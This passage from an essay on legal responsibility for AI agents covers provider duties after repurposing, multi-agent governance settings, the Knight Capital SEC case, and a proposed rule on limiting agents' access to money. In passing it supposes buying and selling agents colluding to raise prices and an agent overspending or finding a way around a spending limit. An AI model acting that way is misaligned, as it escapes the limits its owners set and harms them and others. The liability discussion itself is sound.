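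Gardhouse and colleagues describe a recent amendment under which anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and allow testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system this way. Sharing this information would help, but even good documentation may not be enough to predict what a model will do with a new set of tools.

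Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents from different organisations deal with one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings by who can control the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several organisations may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. If a buying agent and a selling agent drive up a price together there, each owner may be unable to prevent it alone.

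The Knight case suggests that the law can assign at least some responsibility without tracing every choice to a person. Nobody at Knight wrote an instruction to build up billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. The SEC brought its case against the firm, not the technician who missed a server, because Knight had connected its software to the market without adequate controls. The rule also required Knight's chief executive to vouch for those controls in advance by certifying them every year.

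A similar rule could make any organisation that gives an agent access to money, networks or machinery responsible for limiting that access, even if nobody could have predicted the harmful action. Whoever let the vending machine's agent spend money without a suitable limit would then be responsible for the fish. If the organisation had set a sensible limit and the agent had found a way around it, the organisation would have a good claim against the model's developer, provided the developer had known that the model tended to do this and had not disclosed it. If neither could reasonably have known, the law would still have to decide which should bear the loss.
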